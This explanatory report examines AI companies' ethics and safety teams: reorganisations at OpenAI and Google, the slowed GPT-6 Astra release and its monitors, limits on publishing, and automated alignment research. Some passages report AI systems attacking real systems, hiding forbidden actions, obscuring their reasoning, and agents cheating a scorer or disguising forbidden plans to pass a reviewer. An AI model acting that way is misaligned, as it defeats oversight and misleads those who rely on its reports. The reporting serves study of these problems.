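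Bakalar had recently made a similar argument, telling a conference that no AI company should rely on a single employee for its ethics, the Financial Times reported. She presumably meant that other people should share the work, not that a company could do without a specialist. She declined to comment on her departure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a spate of exits from the safety and alignment teams, but OpenAI was also losing senior people from its commercial side, so her departure is weak evidence of a dispute about ethics.

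The preparedness team was more directly connected to releases. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. It also had trouble keeping a leader. Quiñonero Candela, formerly of Facebook, ran it for a time, then became head of recruiting in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising that December for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants the job would be stressful. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026.

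In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of an expected stock-market listing.

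OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. These are the three risk areas that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate subjects, but it is disputed whether those people still form a team.

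The difference between the two descriptions could matter for a risk that spans more than one subject. For example, if an AI agent stole money through a cyberattack and used it to order dangerous biological materials, two leaders would each be responsible for part of the risk. Jain would be expected to see the whole risk if OpenAI's description is accurate, but it is less clear that anyone would if the Financial Times' description is.

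The bodies that advise on and oversee releases are separate from the preparedness team. OpenAI promised in July to report its findings on the Hugging Face break-in to the internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board. A director with his expertise may ask harder questions than most, but he still depends on company staff to run the tests.

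### Google moves its responsibility team

Google has moved its responsible-AI staff back and forth. Its original Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles, belonged to the global affairs division. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began restructuring it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

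That April, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The company had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central trust and safety group.

In August 2026 Erin Woo reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's responsibility unit, with about 90 people, would join global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. She had seen an internal email announcing the move. The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups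 staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises the Journal's report.

Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. It also said the unit would keep its access to models, computing power and headcount.

Both sides have a reasonable argument about independence. Moving the unit out of DeepMind could have made it more independent, because DeepMind builds the models the unit tests, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But global affairs has its own interests, because it represents Google to governments. If the unit finds that a new Gemini model gives useful help to someone planning a chemical attack, global affairs may have to explain that finding to regulators while lobbying them about AI law. Its managers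 might want the problem fixed quickly, but they might also want cautious wording or fewer written records.

Google's promise about access covers what is easiest to measure, such as the unit's computers and its permission to test models. The unit can keep both and still hear about a design decision a month later than it used to, because its members no longer attend the meetings where engineers discuss it. Google itself made this argument in 2024, when it said it was moving teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models.

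The move was also part of a larger loss of independence for DeepMind. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had announced changes to the laboratory in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google did not appoint a successor. The engineers saw this as a further shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. The responsibility staff's fears may partly reflect wider unhappiness at DeepMind.

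DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the reorganisation to early September. Google has released its Gemini 4 models since then, but a finished model does not show whether its testers had to wait longer for information or whether managers took their objections less seriously. A useful early sign would be whether the unit keeps publishing unfavourable results about Gemini.

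### Releases that staff delayed or changed

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, which it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Its unusually detailed posts describe several pauses, and a risk rating was not the only cause. People often mention just one paused training run and attribute it to the rating.

The other cause was the break-in at Hugging Face in July, in which Astra took no part. OpenAI responded by restricting its research systems and, for two weeks, stopping some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them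 without human help.

| What OpenAI paused or delayed | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
| Some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Possible Critical rating | As each activity met the rules |
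| Its largest reinforcement-learning run | Both | 28 August |
| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Critical rating | Release in September |

The reasons come from two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the second of which confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI called the largest run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether the company interrupted a run or postponed one.

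An outside report, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), supports the claim of a delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. Axios suggested that the slowdown could be a first for a frontier AI laboratory.

OpenAI also changed what it released. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop an agent mid-task, accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. It warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

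OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models during research. It also gave its safety, security and research staff a specific duty to intervene. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many of the practitioners Ali and colleagues interviewed would have liked a rule that clear.

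OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra down. The preparedness team may have done some of the early tests before July, and its framework, first published in 2023, supplied the definition of Critical. The decision came after the team's reported break-up, which shows that a written threshold can still affect a release after a company has reorganised the people who applied it. But the break-in had just made the danger obvious to everyone at OpenAI and to several governments, so the decision does not show that the new arrangement works better.

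In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, days before its expected release, because the company wanted to run more safety tests. Anyone can download and alter such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August. The delay produced better evidence for releasing the model, and gathering such evidence is also part of a safety team's job.

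The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had recommended against releasing the Bard chatbot because they thought its statements could be inaccurate and dangerous. According to the newspaper's sources, the reviewers' director removed the recommendation and played down the risks before the assessment went to senior managers. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added other risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Google released Bard in March as a limited experiment and credited the internal debate for that caution. The reviewers' objections may therefore have limited the release, although they did not prevent it.

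The influence of ethics work can be hard to trace. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind since 2017, has argued that an AI system trained to win users' approval will learn to flatter them, because flattery is the easiest way to get it. His work influenced how Google trained Gemini, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language profile *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026). The profile doesn't specify which version changed or by how much, so the claim is hard to check. OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in front of millions of users, but if Gabriel's advice did prevent Gemini from being flattering, there would have been no public failure to report.

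### Whether the work ended and products got worse

The work most clearly ended at Twitter, which dismissed almost everyone who did it. At Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, many or most of the team members stayed at the company, but they did not necessarily keep doing the same work. A fairness specialist who joins a product team may improve its fairness tests, or may be given ordinary engineering work by a manager with other priorities. The companies have not published what the former team members went on to do.

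It is even harder to establish whether products got worse. Researchers reported in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech on Twitter, now X, was about 50% higher in the months after Musk bought the company than in the months before. However, the rise had begun just before the purchase, and Musk also cut the staff who moderated posts and changed the rules on who could use the site. Dismissing a small team that studied algorithms can have caused at most part of the increase.

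Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team by then, but staff from the legal, public policy and engineering departments had reviewed the rules and made the terrible decision to approve them. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The old team might have objected, but nobody can know whether it would have seen the rules or had the power to change them.

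The order of events at OpenAI can be misleading. The Hugging Face break-in happened while the preparedness team still existed, and the Astra slowdown came after the team's reported end, but splitting up the team is very unlikely to have made OpenAI more careful. The closure of the Superalignment team in 2024 probably had little to do with the flattering update of 2025, because that team worked on controlling future systems.

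A company could judge the effect of closing a team much better from its own records. Suppose the team had advised on 50 products but not on another 50 of similar risk. If serious faults per launch rose from 2 to 4 in the first group after the team closed, and from 2 to 3 in the second, the closure might account for one extra fault per launch. The comparison would still need care, because companies usually assign specialists to their riskiest products and tend to close teams while making other cuts.

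### Why closures are easier to find than successes

A team's closure is easier to report than its successes. A closure has a date and a headcount, and former employees are often willing to talk. When a team persuades engineers to fix a fault, the product works a little better than it would have, and the people involved are still employed and bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about faults they caught, since a record of one may help someone sue them over another they missed.

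If only 1% of Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews in the year to June 2026 had ended in a refusal, the company would have stopped about 25 launches, compared with one well-known closure of a team in its history. The real number of stopped launches might be higher or close to zero.

Failed objections are also hard to find. The Bard dispute became public only because people described it to a reporter, and staff who lose a similar argument but stay at the company have good reason to keep quiet. The unreported cases may therefore include failures as well as successes.

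Companies choose which successes to publicise. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown when politicians and regulators were already asking about the Hugging Face break-in, and a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a less prominent decision from the same period, OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model, which had played a key role in the attack. The company has never publicly named that model.

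Repetition makes the best-known closures seem better documented than they are. Several outlets covered Google's move of its responsibility unit, including Blueprint for Free Speech in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, but most of the details come from one Wall Street Journal report. Repeating a story can also introduce errors. In its article about the preparedness team, CTech called Denise Dresser OpenAI's finance chief, although she had run its revenue organisation. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before first publishing the story.

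## What company researchers study and publish

Companies publish very little about individual launch reviews, but they publish some of their research, which outsiders can read and count. Companies also control the process that leads to a paper, and much of their research never becomes one.

### From a research question to a product

A research topic might come from a recent incident, a planned product or a researcher's own interests. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how AI affects people. The team interviews users and looks for patterns in how they use Claude. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 people described what they wanted from AI and what they feared.

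The researchers then need a model to study, and often records of how people use it. Employees can work with versions that nobody outside the company has. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) experimented on a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 saved before most of its safety training. User records need more care because conversations are private. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. But in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that Clio covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build Claude into their products.

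Before a paper comes out, colleagues usually check the science, and other staff look for personal data, trade secrets and legal problems. They may also consider whether the paper will embarrass the company, and most of the known disputes began over that question.

Companies can use research findings in their products without publishing them. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment researchers test Claude and also develop training methods and data for it, so they can act on what they find. A research group with no role in training has to persuade a product team first, and it faces the same launch dates and changes of manager as the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed.

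Model cards are a research idea that became routine. In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that every model should come with a short document stating what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a system that detects smiles in photographs. The card showed that when the system reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

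Google published model cards for two of its cloud vision services in November 2019 and released a toolkit for writing them the next year. Hugging Face adopted the format for the models on its site. By February 2026, five years after Mitchell and Gebru left the company, Google listed model cards as a normal part of launch reporting.

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. They found that developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A card without limitations or test results leaves out most of what Mitchell and her co-authors wanted users to know. Cards can also come too late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, explained that this first release was experimental, and published the card about three weeks later.

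### What paper counts have found

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations to examine corporate research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. In a version revised in January 2026, they report that 34.5% of 519 companies that do AI research had published responsible-AI work.

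Ahmed and colleagues also found that the leading companies, which dominate conventional AI research, publish much less on responsible AI than leading universities do and cover fewer topics. Industry patents rarely cite responsible-AI research, which the researchers take as a sign that it has little influence on commercial technology.

The patent evidence is the weakest part of Ahmed and colleagues' case. Companies patent inventions to keep rivals from copying them, so they have little reason to patent a fairness test or a model card. People can also fill in a model card without citing the 2019 paper. Ahmed and colleagues do discuss other ways research reaches products, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

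Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper.

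By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. This result and that of Ahmed and colleagues seem to conflict because the two groups counted different things. Strauss and colleagues included technical work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and a company can publish many papers on that without writing anything about the law or society. They also looked only at five companies that do a lot of alignment work, and most of the 519 companies are much smaller.

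Strauss and colleagues worried mainly about which safety questions companies study. They found that corporate research was concentrating on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on bias had moved largely to universities. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI in everyday use could do serious damage, and only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives their counts, with rates calculated from their totals of 1,527 company and 3,578 university papers.

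| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
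| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The rates support a narrower criticism than Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Companies wrote relatively little about medicine, misinformation and finance, but they were twice as likely as universities to write about hallucination and other factual errors. The two groups hardly differed in the remaining areas, because neither published much.

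The search terms also missed relevant work. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, which left out any that mentioned only doctors and patients. This probably lowered the figures for both groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 4% and 6% themselves.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to AI researchers' long-standing concern about catastrophic risks from very capable models. Both explanations are plausible. A company that finds a fault before release can fix it quietly, whereas a paper about harm to existing customers could help those customers sue. Researchers who expect future models to be far more dangerous will also choose to study the models rather than their current users. Paper counts can't separate these motives, since both lead to the same kind of paper.

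### Work that never becomes a paper

A count of papers would not include Microsoft's launch reviews, even if every one led to a safer product. It would also leave out the clinicians' work on Copilot Health and most red teaming. Ahmed and colleagues accept that their method misses unpublished work, so a company that has published nothing on responsible AI may still be working on it.

Counts can also leave out published work. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the long documents in which companies report tests of a new model, although much of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about errors appears there. Their data lacked the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. The OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 citations combined.

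Changes in publication counts over time are especially hard to interpret. If a laboratory publishes 100 papers one year and 60 the next, it may have done less research or kept more of it secret. Strauss and colleagues found that published research declined somewhat across their sample between 2023 and 2024, and fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. The possible causes they mention include competitive secrecy and DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the home of the Gemini product.

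Paper counts can also exaggerate a company's efforts. A fairness method that no product team uses counts as much as one that changes a product with a billion users.

### Limits on publication

In December 2020, soon after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review earlier that year for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, bias in Google's own services, or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

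Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is a fair reason to have a lawyer read a paper that uses people's faces, but a much worse one to change the tone of a finding about YouTube-style recommendations, because readers use the tone to judge how serious the authors think a problem is. In February 2021 Google promised its researchers a smoother and more consistent process.

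Google cited scientific quality when it rejected the language-model paper that led to Gebru's departure. In *Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems*, Kahn (2022) describes a later dispute in which Google refused to publish a paper by Satrajit Chatterjee's team. The paper challenged Google research in *Nature* on using AI to design computer chips. Google defended its refusal and said it had dismissed Chatterjee "with cause", without giving details. A colleague said the dismissal was unrelated to Chatterjee's research. Outsiders can't judge a paper's quality from a refusal alone, though the company may well be right that it is poor. Employees also generally need their employer's permission to submit a paper anywhere, so they can't simply try another journal, as they could after a journal's rejection.

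Competition has since become a more common reason for secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, partly through a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that rivals could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than competing models. The company had also reportedly stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might seem hostile to OpenAI. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. A person close to the company said that it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities.

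Some of these restrictions harm the public more than others. If DeepMind keeps a cheaper training method to itself for six months, other laboratories lose some time. But people may choose the wrong model for a sensitive job if the company withholds evidence that Gemini is less safe than a rival.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research about them, because it was itself releasing the technology. The company said that it had expanded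 its economic research and that the work was rigorous.

Both sides' accounts could be true. A team can do careful work and still mislead readers if managers choose which questions it studies or which results it publishes. Suppose a company runs 20 sound studies of its product, and 10 find harm. If it publishes three of those 10 and nine of the others, a quarter of the published studies will report harm, although half of all the studies found it.

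Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the rules are now, because companies don't normally report how many papers they delay, change or reject. They still publish some unflattering results. In Google's FACTS tests in late 2025, for example, even the best model fell well short of full accuracy. But that model was Google's own, so the publication doesn't show whether Google would release a result that put Gemini behind its competitors.

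### How companies choose their priorities now

Safety research at the largest laboratories is moving towards problems with current models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes this change in Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. The team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

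This is partly because a complete explanation has proved difficult. Lindsey also describes a growing need for the practical work. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

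Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey warns that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even so, the path from research to use was unusually short, because the people who study the model work for the company that runs it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It gave up its most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and began choosing problems it could help solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. The team had already reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into parts, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Companies do sometimes publish such negative results, at least when the failure concerns a research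 tool and not a product.

Some research goals now have deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 2027, of finding ways around certain safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants combined in the company's bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had reached the goal with an automated system. The company judged its own success, but it had stated the comparison in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

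Google's list of its recent research is broader, covering robots, cyberattacks, agents that trade with one another and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2030. It also includes users' mental wellbeing, but its main example under mental health is a partnership with the Wellcome Trust on using AI to treat anxiety, depression and psychosis. That work is worthwhile but separate from the question of whether a chatbot makes some users more anxious.

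The move towards practical work should make research easier to use, but if every team chose projects that could produce useful results within 18 months, nobody would be working on problems that needed five years. However, a method that takes five years to develop may be useless if the models it was designed for have been replaced by then.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI may make some of this research much cheaper. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including flattery, deception, hallucination, social bias and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the model's score and posted the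 result on a forum where the other agents could build on it.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, so an agent could not succeed by training for only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

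The agents reduced all ten problems. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Behaviour in simulated conversations of one to five turns also improved in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. Cost may matter more than who had the better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the participants were paid $150.

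In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained the early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, the copy scored 65% on an automated safety audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the copy's score on that particular audit, so the result probably overstates the improvement. Still, the training used only about 2,400 examples, and the result suggests that the method could be useful for real products.

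A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that the monitor had flagged, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

All of this depends on a test that measures the right thing. An agent told to raise engagement at Facebook in 2016 would have succeeded, whether or not the result was good for users. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods and then refine the best ones. If fixing a measurable failure comes to cost only a few hundred dollars, the hard part will be deciding what counts as a failure and noticing the ones nobody has measured. Companies may also be tempted to favor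 problems that already have a score. This method would work poorly for a chatbot that slowly makes some people dependent on it, because each experiment would have to last months.

### Company money and independent research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies can distort academic research as tobacco companies did. From 1954, American tobacco firms funded scientific research through a joint committee while publicly disputing that smoking caused cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies similarly use research money to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions individual scientists choose, and find academics sympathetic to their views.

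Company funding can influence what honest scientists study. A professor who hopes to renew a grant may study how to make a face-recognition system fairer rather than whether the police should use one at all. Her results can be entirely correct, and other researchers with similar grants may make the same choice. Abdalla and Abdalla found that, of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

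Company support can also bring personal contact. Google pairs each winner of its academic research awards with a sponsor from its own research staff. The sponsor may help a professor get data or understand a product, but may also make her more reluctant to criticise that product.

The comparison with tobacco shows how funding could bias research, but not how much it has biased research on AI. Measuring that would require comparing company-funded studies with other studies of the same question, as researchers have done in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 1.3 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions. AI research may have a similar problem, but its size can't be inferred from the medical figure. The comparison is also unfair to some company researchers, such as Mitchell and Gebru, who have criticised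 technology that their employers were developing, in their case language models.

Defenders of company research reply that only insiders can answer some questions. Even Strauss and colleagues, who criticize the companies, list four things that only insiders have: records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can measure how often a chatbot gets the news wrong by asking it thousands of questions, as the European broadcasters did, but they can't find out how often real users ask about the news or what those users do with a wrong answer.

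A study that OpenAI published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 shows how valuable access to a company's data can be. The researchers used software to look for emotional attachment in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which no university could have studied without OpenAI's help. They also ran a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants largely decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause. OpenAI also published a finding that was awkward for its product, which counts against the idea that companies release only good news.

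But the need for access is a reason to give it to more people rather than leave the research to employees. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share privacy-protected records, with different access for different groups. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, much as American banks do when they report suspicious payments.

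Anthropic has voluntarily released a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude. Outsiders can use such data to check a company's conclusions and study their own questions, but how much they can discover depends on who selects the records. If a company releases only the conversations it considers safe to share, the ones that went badly wrong may be missing.
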